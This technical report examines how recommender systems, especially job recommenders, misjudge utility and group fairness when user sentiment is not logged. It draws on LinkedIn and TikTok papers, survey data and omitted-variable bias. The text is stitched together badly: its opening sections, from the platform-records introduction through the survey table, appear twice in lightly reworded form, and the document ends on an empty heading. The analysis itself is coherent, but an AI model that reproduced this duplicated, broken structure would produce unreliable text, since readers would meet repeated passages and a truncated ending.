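# Unobservable Outcomes in Recommender Evaluation: Estimating Utility and Fairness When User Sentiment Is Not Recorded

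## What platforms record and what users experience

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person. Video apps, online shops, social networks and job boards all depend on these systems. The companies that run them judge them mainly by what users do next, such as whether they click, how long they watch, and whether they buy or apply. Researchers studying whether a system serves different groups equally well usually start from records of the same behavior.

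Platform records omit some of what users experience. A job seeker who sees a posting may feel encouraged, or may conclude that nobody wants a person with their training, and the platform may log a view without a click in both cases. An *observed outcome*, written Y, is something a platform logs after showing an item, such as a click or an application. An *unobservable outcome*, written S, is an effect that matters to the user but leaves no record the platform can use. One example is sentiment, meaning how the user feels about what the system showed them.

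### How a job recommender picks a job

*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from LinkedIn, uses a job recommender to explain how these systems work. No platform can evaluate every open job for every visitor, so a first stage, called retrieval, narrows the jobs to a shortlist. Several statistical models then assess each job on the shortlist, each predicting the chance of one outcome for that user, such as a view, a click or an application. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products and shows the job with the highest total. These *serving weights*, written α, are a business decision about how much a click is worth relative to an application.

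Other job platforms have a similar design. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?*, a post on the company's engineering blog, describes models whose predictions feed a re-ranking phase, where they help order the jobs, scale bids and apply score thresholds. The post is about a disagreement between teams over whether to judge a new model by how well it predicts or by product metrics, both of which are calculated from the logs.

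LinkedIn's InstaJob, which notifies members of newly posted jobs, uses such a weighted sum. LinkedIn withholds the exact form, but *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) presents it as counting an application that gets a recruiter's attention as 1, an application that gets none as α, and everything else as zero. A notification that annoyed the member therefore scores the same as one the member never noticed. The paper explicitly treats a recommendation as successful if the viewer adopts it.

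*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports LinkedIn tests in which a new system raised applications across the site by 1.5% and "successful" job search sessions by 1%. A session is successful if the user applies for a job, saves one or sets up a job alert. This definition includes sessions in which a user applies for yet another unsuitable job out of desperation.

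### What the system is supposed to maximize

Hsu and colleagues make the idea of a recommendation's worth precise. Suppose the platform logs K outcomes, Y₁ to Y_K. For each group of users g there is a set of *preference weights*, α₁∗(g) to α_K∗(g), which express how much each outcome truly counts for people in that group. The *utility* of the system to the group is then the expected weighted sum of what actually happens:

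U(g) = E[ Σₖ αₖ∗(g) · Yₖ ]

E stands for the average over the group's users and the jobs the system shows them. The system ranks jobs using a score of the same form, but with predictions instead of real outcomes and the platform's serving weights α instead of the group's preference weights α∗(g).

A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Job A has a 20% chance of a click and a 2% chance of an application, while job B has a 12% chance of a click and a 4% chance of an application. With serving weights of 1 for a click and 10 for an application, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.52, so the system shows B. Suppose that for one group an application is worth only three clicks, perhaps because its members mostly browse to learn about salaries. For them A is worth 0.26 and B is worth 0.24, so the system shows them the less valuable job even though its predictions are accurate.

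Lemma 2.3 of the paper gives the conditions under which this cannot happen. If the models are calibrated, meaning that their predicted chances match the true ones, and the serving weights equal the preference weights, then showing the job with the highest score maximizes utility. This follows because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so each job's score equals its expected utility to that user. Calibration on average across the site is not enough, because a model that predicts a 1% chance of application for every job can be right on average and still be useless for choosing between two jobs. The choice is also limited to the shortlist, so it excludes any better job that retrieval has dropped.

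The lemma matters for fairness because it implies that two groups with different preference weights cannot both get their ideal ranking from one set of serving weights, however accurate the models are for each group. Hsu and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to examine what the whole system delivers to each group, not just the individual models. (Their 2025 version, published in a conference volume under a slightly different title, links this system-level view to the EU's AI Act.) The quantity to watch is the *utility gap*, the difference in average utility between two groups of users.

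This is *viewer-side fairness*, meaning fairness among the people who receive recommendations. Much of the literature instead deals with fairness among the people or items being recommended. For example, in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) ask whether relevant items from different groups of providers get equal exposure. The exposure part of that question is easy to answer from logs, because the platform knows where it placed each item. Viewer-side fairness concerns what people got out of a recommendation, which the platform doesn't know directly.

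Now add an outcome that is not on the list. If sentiment matters to users, their utility has one more term:

U(g) = E[ Σₖ αₖ∗(g) · Yₖ + β(g) · S ]

Here β(g) is the preference weight that group g puts on the unobservable outcome. Lemma 2.3 covers only the first part of the sum, so a platform can meet both of its conditions and still rank badly by the longer formula. The platform's usual calibration checks will not reveal this, because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes and S is not recorded. Tuning does not solve the problem either. Hsu and colleagues propose Bayesian optimization, an automated search that tries out settings and keeps those that score well, to balance total utility against equity between groups. Such a search improves whatever quantity it is given, and a utility figure computed from logs does not include S.

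Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their Appendix D. They distinguish outcomes that are impossible to capture, such as whether a job seeker agrees with an employer's mission, from outcomes that a platform could capture but leaves out for simplicity. They also note that such abstract factors are hard to value relative to others. For example, it is unclear how many clicks believing in an employer's mission is worth. To address this, they propose user research, split by group to reveal any differences in what people value.

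The appendix is qualitative and contains no experiment, so it provides no evidence on how much of users' utility the omitted outcomes account for or whether the proposed research would recover it. "Impossible to capture" should be read narrowly to mean that a platform cannot get the information from its logs, since people can say whether they agree with an employer's mission if someone asks them. By contrast, an engineer can add back an outcome that was omitted for simplicity. Perfect measurement would not resolve the difficulty about relative value, because a platform that knew every user's sentiment exactly would still have to determine β(g).

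### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

People who work on recommender systems often speak of missing labels or partial feedback, and the phrases cover situations that need different cures.

The most familiar unrecorded outcome is how a user would have responded to an item the system never showed. If a person was never shown a job, nobody knows whether they would have applied. *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TikTok and its parent company ByteDance, gives a small example of how badly this can mislead. In the example, a system has shown 100 videos from each of two groups of creators to users who wanted them. If those were all the wanted videos, each group's wanted videos had a 100% chance of being recommended. If the first group had another 100 wanted videos that the system never showed, that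 group's rate falls to 50%. The log of shown videos is identical in both cases, so no calculation on that log can distinguish a perfectly fair system from an unfair one.

Dong and colleagues propose using random traffic. For a small share of requests, typically fewer than one in a thousand, the system picks items at random from the whole pool and records what users do with them. An evaluator can use these records to estimate how many wanted items there are in each group, including items the system normally passes over. The method works, and Dong and colleagues prove that its error shrinks as the random traffic grows. In their TikTok data, a video counts as wanted if any one of six logged signals is positive: the user liked it, shared it, followed its creator, downloaded it, watched it for long enough or watched it to the end. Random traffic supplies these signals for videos that would otherwise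 have had none, but a user who watches a video to the end and regrets it is still counted as having wanted it.

Other outcomes are observable but arrive late. A click takes a second, while a hire can take months, and a company that wants to decide this week whether to launch a new ranking cannot wait that long. *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics* (Duan, 2021) presents LinkedIn's solution, a "predicted confirmed hire" that stands in for the real one. Few final outcomes may be available when a decision is due. In an illustration from *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), users join an experiment in ten successive cohorts, and at a review just before the end of the third week, seven cohorts have joined but only two have final outcomes. Once the remaining outcomes arrive, the evaluator can check the stand-in against them.

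An experience that leaves no record is harder to recover than the outcome of an item that was never shown or an outcome that arrives late. The system did show the item, so random traffic adds nothing, and the missing value will not arrive later. The gap is also easy to overlook because the row in the log looks complete, with an item, a user, a time, and a click or no click.

### People who keep watching what they do not want

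*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first posted in late 2024) reports two surveys about two states between interest and disinterest. *Hesitation* is when a user is unsure whether an item interests them and has to put in some effort to find out. *Tolerance* is when early curiosity turns into engagement the user does not want but continues anyway. Most systems log both as a click and count the click as a success.

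The surveys ran on CSDN, a large Chinese site for software developers, and drew 6,644 and 3,864 responses. Zou and colleagues excluded people who said they were not aware of recommender systems in their daily lives, which left 5,556 and 2,879 responses. To avoid suggesting abstract labels to respondents, they mostly described situations, such as when you assume you are interested in something and find out after a while that you are not.

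| Question, in short | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Have you ever hesitated over a recommended item? | 94% |
| Does clicking on a product and going no further imply that you are not truly interested? | 90% |
| Does skimming or speeding through a video suggest that you are not genuinely interested? | 88% |
| After spending considerable time on something that turns out not to interest you, do you feel frustrated, annoyed or that you wasted your time? | 59% |
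| If this kept happening, would you ultimately stop using the platform? | 70% |

These figures establish that regret exists and that plenty of people recognize it, but I would not read them as its prevalence among users in general. The respondents were largely technical people on one website, and the wording of the questions makes a yes likely. A single occasion is enough to answer yes to "Have you ever hesitated", for example. The 70% who would leave are predicting their own behavior in a situation the questionnaire describes as consistently bad, and people are not very good at such predictions. Zou and colleagues also published results only for the questions discussed in the main text, for business reasons. The questions that appeared in both surveys did get answers within two percentage points of each other, so the figures are at least stable for this population.

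## What platforms record and what users experience

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection to show each user. Video apps, online shops, social networks and job boards all depend on these systems. The companies that run them judge them mainly by what users do next, such as whether they click, how long they watch, and whether they buy or apply. Researchers who study whether a system serves different groups equally well usually start from records of the same behavior.

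A job seeker who sees a posting may feel encouraged, or may conclude that nobody wants a person with their training, and in both cases the platform may log only a view without a click. An *observed outcome*, written Y, is something a platform logs after showing an item, such as a click or an application. An *unobservable outcome*, written S, is an effect that matters to the user but leaves no record the platform can use. One example is sentiment, meaning how the user feels about what the system showed them.

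### How a job recommender picks a job

*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from LinkedIn, uses a job recommender to explain how recommender systems work. A platform can't evaluate every open job for every visitor, so a first stage, called retrieval, selects a shortlist. For each job on the shortlist, several statistical models each predict the chance of one outcome for that user, such as a view, a click or an application. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products and shows the job with the highest total. These *serving weights*, written α, are a business decision about how much a click counts relative to an application.

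Other job platforms have a similar design. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?*, a post on the company's engineering blog, describes models whose predictions feed a re-ranking phase, where they help order the jobs, scale bids and apply score thresholds. The post is about a disagreement between teams that wanted to judge a new model by how well it predicted and teams that wanted to use product metrics, both of which are calculated from the logs.

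LinkedIn's InstaJob, which notifies members of newly posted jobs, uses such a weighted sum. LinkedIn withholds the exact form, but in the version that *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) presents, an application that gets a recruiter's attention counts as 1, an application that gets none counts as α, and everything else counts as 0. A notification that annoyed the member therefore scores the same as one the member never noticed. The paper states explicitly that a recommendation succeeds if the viewer adopts it.

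*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports LinkedIn tests in which a new system raised applications across the site by 1.5% and "successful" job search sessions by 1%. A session counts as successful if the user applies for a job, saves one or sets up a job alert, even if the user is applying out of desperation for yet another unsuitable job.

### What the system is supposed to maximize

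Hsu and colleagues make the idea of a recommendation's worth precise. Suppose the platform logs K outcomes, and write Yₖ for any one of them. For each group of users g there is a set of *preference weights*, αₖ∗(g), which express how much each outcome truly counts for people in that group. The *utility* of the system to the group is then the expected weighted sum of what actually happens:

U(g) = E[ Σₖ αₖ∗(g) · Yₖ ]

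E stands for the average over the group's users and the jobs the system shows them. The system ranks jobs by a score of the same form, but with predictions instead of real outcomes and the platform's serving weights α instead of the group's preference weights α∗(g).

Even with accurate predictions, a recommender can show users the wrong job if its weights don't match their preferences. In a hypothetical example, job A has a 20% chance of a click and a 2% chance of an application, while job B has 12% and 4%. With serving weights of 1 for a click and 10 for an application, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.52, so the system shows B. But for some users an application may be worth only three clicks, perhaps because they mostly browse to learn what the market pays. The system still shows them B, although A is worth 0.26 to them and B only 0.24.

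Lemma 2.3 of the paper gives conditions under which this cannot happen. If the models are calibrated, meaning that their predicted chances match the true ones, and the serving weights equal the preference weights, then showing the job with the highest score maximizes utility. This is because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so each job's score equals its expected utility to the user, and no rule can do better on average than choosing the highest score. The predictions must be calibrated for each user and job. A model that predicts a 1% chance of application for every job may be right on average across the site, but it is useless for choosing between two jobs. The choice is also only as good as the shortlist, since a job that retrieval has dropped cannot be shown.

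This affects fairness because two groups with different preference weights will generally not both get their ideal ranking from one set of serving weights, however accurate the models are for each group. Hsu and colleagues conclude that auditing the models one at a time is not enough, and that evaluators must examine what the whole system delivers to each group. (The version they published in a conference volume in 2025, under a slightly different title, links this system-level view to the EU's AI Act.) The relevant measure is the *utility gap*, the difference in average utility between two groups of users.

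This is *viewer-side fairness*, or fairness among the people who receive recommendations. Much of the literature deals instead with the people or items that a system recommends. In *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, for instance, Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) ask whether relevant items from different groups of providers get equal exposure. The exposure half of that question is easy to answer from logs, because the platform records where it placed each item. Viewer-side fairness requires comparing what people got out of their recommendations, which the platform does not directly observe.

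Now add an outcome that is not on the list. If sentiment matters to users, their utility has one more term:

U(g) = E[ Σₖ αₖ∗(g) · Yₖ + β(g) · S ]

Here β(g) is the preference weight that group g puts on the unobservable outcome. Lemma 2.3 covers only the first part of the sum, so a platform can meet both of its conditions and still rank badly by the longer formula. The platform's usual calibration checks will not reveal this, because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and S is not recorded. Tuning does not solve the problem either. Hsu and colleagues propose Bayesian optimization, an automated search that tries out settings and keeps those that score well, to balance total utility against equity between groups. Such a search improves whatever quantity it is given, and a utility figure computed from the logs does not include S.

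Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their Appendix D. They distinguish outcomes impossible to capture, such as whether a job seeker agrees with an employer's mission, from outcomes that a platform could capture but leaves out for simplicity. They also point out that it is hard to assign relative values to such abstract factors, for example to decide how many clicks believing in an employer's mission is worth. They propose user research, split by group so that it can reveal differences in what people value.

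The appendix is qualitative. It reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence on how much of users' utility comes from the omitted outcomes or whether user research would recover it. "Impossible to capture" also needs a narrow reading, namely that a platform cannot infer the outcome from its logs. People can still say whether they agree with an employer's mission if someone asks them. By contrast, an engineer can add back an outcome that a platform omits for simplicity. Even a platform that knew every user's sentiment exactly would still face the difficulty about relative value, because it would have to decide on β(g).

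### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

People who work on recommender systems often speak of missing labels or partial feedback, and the phrases cover situations that need different cures.

The most familiar gap in the records concerns items that the system never showed. If a job stayed off a person's screen, nobody knows whether that person would have applied. *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TikTok and its parent company ByteDance, uses a small example to show how badly this can mislead. A system has shown users 100 videos they wanted from each of two groups of creators. In one version of the example, there were no other wanted videos, so the system found everything it should have for both groups. In the other, the system failed to show 100 more wanted videos from the first group, so its success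 rate for that group is one half. The log of shown videos is identical in both versions, so no calculation on that log can tell a perfectly fair system from an unfair one.

Dong and colleagues propose using random traffic. For a small share of requests, usually fewer than one in a thousand, the system picks items at random from the whole pool and records what users do with them. From these records an evaluator can estimate how many wanted items each group has, including those the normal system passes over. Dong and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks as the random traffic grows. In their TikTok data, a video counts as wanted if any one of six logged signals shows that the user liked it, shared it, downloaded it, followed its creator, watched it for long enough or watched it to the end. Random traffic supplies these signals for videos that would otherwise have had none,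 but a user who watches a video to the end and regrets it is still counted as having preferred it.

Other outcomes are only delayed. A hire can take months, too long for a company that wants to decide this week whether to launch a new ranking. *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics* (Duan, 2021) describes how LinkedIn uses a "predicted confirmed hire" in place of the actual one. In an illustration from *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), users join an experiment in ten successive cohorts. At a review just before the end of the third week, seven cohorts have joined but only two have final outcomes. Once the delayed outcomes arrive, the evaluator can check the surrogate against them.

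An experience that leaves no record is harder to deal with. The system did show the item, so showing items at random won't recover the missing value, and neither will waiting. The gap is also easy to overlook because the log row looks complete, with an item, a user, a time, and a click or no click.

### People who keep watching what they do not want

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first posted in late 2024) reports two surveys about experiences of this kind. It defines *hesitation* as uncertainty about whether an item is interesting that takes the user some effort to resolve. *Tolerance* is engagement that begins with curiosity and that the user continues after it becomes unwanted. Most systems log the whole episode as a click and count the click as a success.

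Zou and colleagues ran the surveys on CSDN, a large Chinese site for software developers, and received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. They kept 5,556 and 2,879 after removing people who failed a screening question about whether they noticed recommender systems in daily life. The surveys mostly described situations, such as assuming you are interested in something and finding out after a while that you are not, instead of using abstract labels.

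| Question, in short | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Have you ever hesitated over a recommended item? | 94% |
| Does clicking on a product and going no further imply that you are not truly interested? | 90% |
| Does skimming or speeding through a video suggest that you are not genuinely interested? | 88% |
| After spending considerable time on something that turns out not to interest you, do you feel frustrated, annoyed or that you wasted your time? | 59% |
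| If this kept happening, would you ultimately stop using the platform? | 70% |

These figures are decent evidence that regret exists and that plenty of people recognize it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is among users in general. The respondents were largely technical people on one website, and some of the questions, such as "Have you ever hesitated", are easy to answer yes to. The 70% who said they would leave were predicting their own behavior in a situation that the questionnaire describes as consistently bad, and Zou and colleagues caution that such claims need checking against what people do. The questions that appeared in both surveys got answers within two percentage points of each other, so the figures are at least stable for this population.

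### Why more logging does not solve it

When clicks are too coarse a measure, engineers can also log how far a person scrolled, how long they stayed, and whether they sped the video up. This helps with outcomes that a platform left out for simplicity. Using it to measure sentiment faces a problem much like the one in the TikTok example, but there is no random traffic to help solve it.

A platform's log might show that 100 people in each of two groups of job seekers opened a recommended posting and closed it within ten seconds. All 200 may have left content after seeing that the salary was too low, or the 100 in one group may have left because they found the posting demeaning. The utility gap between the groups differs in these two cases, even though the log is the same. Finer measurements might also differ, but interpreting them would require knowing which pattern goes with which feeling.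 That can't be learned from the measurements alone, and requires at least some people whose feelings are known from another source.

In a survey by Zou and colleagues, 59% of the people asked said that spending considerable time on something that turned out not to interest them left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted their time. The other 41% did not say so, though their logged behavior might have been identical. To study logs from the video app Kuaishou, the researchers had to define tolerance as watching a smaller share of a video than the user's own average, which nearly everyone does some of the time, whether or not they regret it.

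Zou and colleagues also ran field tests on a Chinese video platform, with 80,000 users in each experimental group, in which the ranking model stopped treating such short views as full successes. Next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another, while time spent watching fell. The researchers suggest that the shorter sessions may reflect less indecision. That is plausible, and the gain in retention is a reason to interpret clicks more carefully. But users may have watched less because they found less worth watching. Retention is also a logged behavior, and the same paper notes that people return to a service out of habit or for lack of an alternative. Some users click or hide items to steer the algorithm, whatever they think of those items, and a more detailed log would still include these actions.

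Behavioral data can be more informative when combined with a theory of why people act. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two randomized experiments with the French public employment service and interpreted the results through a model of job search. In the model, a person applies when a job looks good enough to justify the risk of rejection, so whether they apply shows only whether applying seemed worthwhile, not by how much. Two vacancies can draw applications equally often, yet if the chance of being hired is 20% for one and 2% for the other, showing the first is worth ten times as much to the job seeker. Ranking by predicted applications is therefore wrong in principle, but in their data it came fairly close to the best ranking the model allows. A ranking that also used preferences and hiring chances came closer.

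That result is encouraging for anyone who has only logs, but it measures welfare as the model defines it. The model includes the psychological distress of rejection, which is a clear example of an unobservable outcome. Both this distress and the effort of applying deter people from seeking jobs they are unlikely to get. In the formula for when a person applies, the term that depends on the chance of being hired contains the sum of the two. Applications can therefore show how strongly the risk of rejection deters people, but separating the distress from the effort requires further assumptions.

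## How leaving out an outcome distorts estimates of utility and group gaps

An evaluator who calculates utility from logs can include only the recorded outcomes, so the estimate for each group is off by that group's average of β(g) · S, the sentiment term in the utility formula. If job seekers usually feel a little discouraged by their recommendations, the platform overestimates the utility of its service to them, and the overestimate is largest for people who mind discouragement most.

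A comparison between two groups contains an error for each group, and these may cancel or compound. Write S₁ and S₀ for average sentiment in groups 1 and 0, and β₁ and β₀ for the weights the groups put on it. Subtracting group 0's utility from group 1's gives

true gap = gap in the logs + β₁S₁ − β₀S₀

Adding and subtracting β₀S₁ shows where the missing amount comes from:

β₁S₁ − β₀S₀ = (β₁ − β₀)S₁ + β₀(S₁ − S₀)

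The term (β₁ − β₀)S₁ reflects one group caring more about how recommendations make them feel, and β₀(S₁ − S₀) reflects one group having a worse experience. Hsu and colleagues discuss only the first, arguing that leaving out an unobservable outcome hurts the group that puts more weight on it. But a group can also be hurt when everyone has the same preferences, for example if older job seekers keep getting postings that ask for "digital natives".

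The error can be split in more than one way. Suppose β₁ is 0.8, β₀ is 0.4, S₁ is −0.2 and S₀ is 0.1, so that the gap missing from the logs is −0.20. The formula above attributes −0.08 to caring and −0.12 to experience. The error also equals (β₁ − β₀)S₀ + β₁(S₁ − S₀), which attributes +0.04 to caring and −0.24 to experience. Group 1's greater caring now seems to narrow the gap instead of widening it. Both splits add up to −0.20, so evaluators can rely on the total more than on either split.

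The total depends on what counts as zero sentiment. Moving the zero point by 0.1 for everyone changes the gap in this example by 0.04, because the groups have different weights. A sensible zero is how the user would have felt without the recommendation, since utility is supposed to measure what the recommendation added.

### Two jobs and two groups

A hypothetical example shows how a platform can measure perfect equality between two groups while serving one of them badly. The platform and all its users give a click a weight of 1 and an application a weight of 4, and every prediction is correct. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and group 0 gives it a weight of 0.1 while group 1 gives it a weight of 1.0. Job A gets more clicks and applications than job B but leaves people feeling worse, perhaps because the posting advertises a salary that few applicants will get.

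| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of an application | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average sentiment | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Platform's score | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| True utility for group 0 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| True utility for group 1 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The platform shows job A to everyone. Utility estimated from its logs is 0.70 in both groups, so the platform sees no gap. True utility is 0.40 in group 1 and 0.67 in the other group, a gap of 0.27. The whole gap comes from the groups' difference in caring, since job A makes both groups feel the same.

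The gap is smaller than group 1's loss. Job B would have been worth 0.82 to them, and under the platform's choice they lose 0.42 of that, or about half. Showing job B to everyone would instead put group 0 behind by 0.27, and it would raise average utility only if group 1 made up more than 22% of users.

The best result for both groups is to show job A to group 0 and job B to group 1. That leaves a gap of 0.15 in group 1's favor, so the result with the smallest gap is not always the best one. Choosing jobs by group may also raise legal problems. Hsu and colleagues assume that a platform uses the same serving weights for everyone, because tailoring them to demographic groups raises concerns about disparate treatment.

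Fairness rules meant to help someone other than the user can also worsen the effects of errors about what users want. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, prove that a rule guaranteeing exposure to every item can, in the worst case, send users with uncertain preferences the items that people like least overall. In their test on a recommender for research preprints, however, such rules did not on average increase the harm to users from misjudged preferences.

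### How large the gap between similar users can get

Two groups may get different utility partly because their members have different skills and work histories. Hsu and colleagues separate this from unequal results for users who look the same to the platform. They weight each kind of user in proportion to p₁p₀/(p₁ + p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are that kind's shares of the two groups. If nurses are 10% of each group, this expression equals 0.05. If they are 19% of one group and 1% of the other, it is below 0.01. The comparison therefore gives the most weight to kinds of users who are common in both groups.

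Their Theorem 3.1 sets a ceiling on the gap between similar users when everyone gets the same serving weights:

Σₖ E[ |αₖ∗(1) − αₖ∗(0)| · |Yₖ − fₖ| + |αₖ − αₖ∗(0)| · fₖ + |αₖ − αₖ∗(1)| · fₖ ]

Here fₖ is the model's prediction for outcome k, and E averages over the similar users and the jobs they see. The product |αₖ∗(1) − αₖ∗(0)| · |Yₖ − fₖ| multiplies the prediction error by the difference between the groups' preferences. The other products grow as the serving weight moves away from what each group wants. To prove the theorem, Hsu and colleagues write out the difference in utility, add and subtract the predictions and serving weights, and replace differences with their absolute values.

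The ceiling can be far above the actual gap. Suppose an application is worth 10 to group 0 and 3 to group 1, the serving weight is 10, and the model correctly predicts a 4% chance of an application. The gap is 7 × 0.04 = 0.28, but the ceiling is about 0.82. The excess comes entirely from prediction error. Even a perfect model has this error, because each person either applies or doesn't, while the prediction is always 0.04.

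Hsu and colleagues do not apply the theorem to unobservable outcomes, but it is straightforward to extend. A platform that ignores sentiment in effect predicts that sentiment is zero and gives it a serving weight of zero. Every product containing the prediction is then zero, and the ceiling rises by the average of |β₁ − β₀| · |S|. In the two-job example, the ceiling for clicks and applications is zero because the platform and both groups give these outcomes the same weights. The sentiment term raises it to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which equals the true gap.

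This result will usually be less precise. The amount added to the ceiling depends on how strong users' feelings are, whether positive or negative. If half the users feel encouraged and half feel equally discouraged, the ceiling rises even though average sentiment is zero and the true gap is unchanged.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the platform's data describe users fully enough that outcomes don't depend on group among people with the same features. Hsu and colleagues shuffled the gender labels to satisfy this assumption in a test on movie ratings. A platform can check the assumption for clicks by comparing similar users from each group, but it can't do so for sentiment, which it doesn't record. The assumption is also less plausible for sentiment. A job posting with photographs of an all-male team may put off a female engineer and have no effect on a male colleague with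 an identical résumé. If similar users from different groups do feel differently, the ceiling must also include a term for the difference in their experience, the average of β₀ · |S₁ − S₀|.

### Weights fitted to what users report

So far the platform has known what clicks and applications are worth to users, but in practice it would have to estimate this. It might ask a sample of users how valuable each recommendation was, then use regression to find the weights on clicks and applications that best fit the answers. The answers would reflect sentiment too, so leaving sentiment out of the regression would change the weights on any outcomes correlated with it.

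Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. For linear regression, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a formula that in this report's notation becomes

fitted α = α∗ + βδ

where δ is the weight on the same outcome in a regression that uses the recorded outcomes to predict S. The fitted weight is wrong only if sentiment matters to users (β is not zero) and is related to the recorded outcome once the others are taken into account (δ is not zero).

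Suppose a click is truly worth 1 and β is 1. Half of all clicks are on honest postings, which give users a sentiment of +0.2, and half are on misleading ones, which give −0.6. Users who don't click have a sentiment of zero. Average sentiment after a click is then −0.2, so the fitted weight is 0.8. This describes the current system better than the true weight of 1 does, because users get 0.8 from an average click.

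The trouble starts when the platform changes its ranker. Suppose a new version attracts more clicks, mostly by showing more misleading postings:

| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 recommendations | 100 | 120 |
| Share of clicks on misleading postings | 50% | 80% |
| True value of an average click | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Total value, estimated with the old weight | 80 | 96 |
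| Total value, true | 80 | 67 |

The platform's estimate rises by 20% while true value falls by 16%. This happens because the fitted weight depended on which postings people were clicking on, and the new ranker changed that, so the estimate was wrong even though the survey and the regression were sound. The problem is hard to avoid because platforms usually fit such weights to build a new ranker.

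Fitted weights can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose both groups value clicks equally but group 1 sees more misleading postings. The fitted weight on a click will be lower for group 1, and an evaluator might conclude that its members care less about clicks, when the platform is actually showing them worse postings. User research split by group, which Hsu and colleagues recommend, could lead to this mistake if it doesn't measure sentiment separately.

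The bias also arises outside linear regression. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) derive a general version for many kinds of causal estimate, including ones that use machine learning. They also show that an evaluator can bound the possible bias by judging how much the omitted variables could plausibly explain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes how the travel site Booking.com used this approach.

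### Omitted payoffs

Testing a new ranker on randomly chosen users lets a platform attribute a difference in clicks to the ranker, but it doesn't correct for an unrecorded outcome. If the platform judges the ranker only by clicks and applications, its estimate of the change in utility omits β times the change in sentiment, however many users take part in the test.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this problem *omitted payoff bias*. An algorithm may do better on the outcome it predicts and worse on other things that matter to the decision. They study bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judges must consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. In a simulation, an algorithm released as many people as the judges did but chose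 them by predicted risk, which cut failures to appear by 24.7%.

That would not be an improvement if the judges were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for something else, such as less violence or more racial equity. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. Choosing whom to jail by the risk of failure to appear also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 90.1% of the people in jail under the algorithm and 88.9% under the judges. Holding the number of people jailed from each minority group to the judges' level preserved almost all of the reduction in missed court dates.

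The data did not include defendants' jobs or family circumstances, which judges might also care about. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those eight moved their decisions toward the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing everything they cared about would have ignored the guidelines. This is weaker evidence than the checks on recorded crimes, since judges may follow official guidelines out of deference.

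Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the decision is supposed to depend on so few considerations. They warn against drawing similar conclusions about sentencing, where retribution and remorse also matter but aren't measured in the data. Recommending jobs or videos seems closer to sentencing in this respect. A platform can check whether a ranker that raises applications also changes how often people save or hide jobs, but it can't check the effect on sentiment without first collecting some data on sentiment.

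### When the omission does no harm

Leaving sentiment out is sometimes fine, depending on what the estimate is for. The estimated utility of a group is correct if the group's average sentiment is zero or its members don't care about sentiment. The estimated gap between two groups is correct if sentiment contributes equally to both groups' utility (β₁S₁ = β₀S₀), even when both utility estimates are wrong. A test of a new ranker correctly estimates the change in a group's utility if the ranker doesn't change that group's average sentiment.

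Leaving out sentiment matters for ranking only if including it would change the order. It can't change the order if every job on the shortlist would make the user feel the same way, and small differences in sentiment may not change it either. In the two-job example, job A leads by 0.18 and the jobs differ in sentiment by 0.6, so job A is the right choice for anyone whose β is below 0.3.

A platform can also rank correctly without measuring sentiment if recorded outcomes predict it well enough. Suppose expected sentiment equals δ times the chance of a click. Then a serving weight of α∗ + βδ on clicks includes sentiment. But this relationship has to hold with the same δ for every job and stay true when the ranker changes, which it did not in the example of the misleading postings. Groups with different values of β would still need different weights.

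An omission may be harmless for one purpose but harmful for another. If both groups in the two-job example had a β of 1.0, the logs would correctly show no gap, but the platform would still be giving everyone a job worth 0.40 instead of one worth 0.82. An audit that measured only the gap would pass this system.

These conditions all involve β or S, so a platform can't confirm them from its logs and has to argue for them case by case. The argument may be easy for a list of nearly identical warehouse jobs, but it is much harder for news, dating or anything else that people have strong feelings about.

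### When the average improves and most users lose

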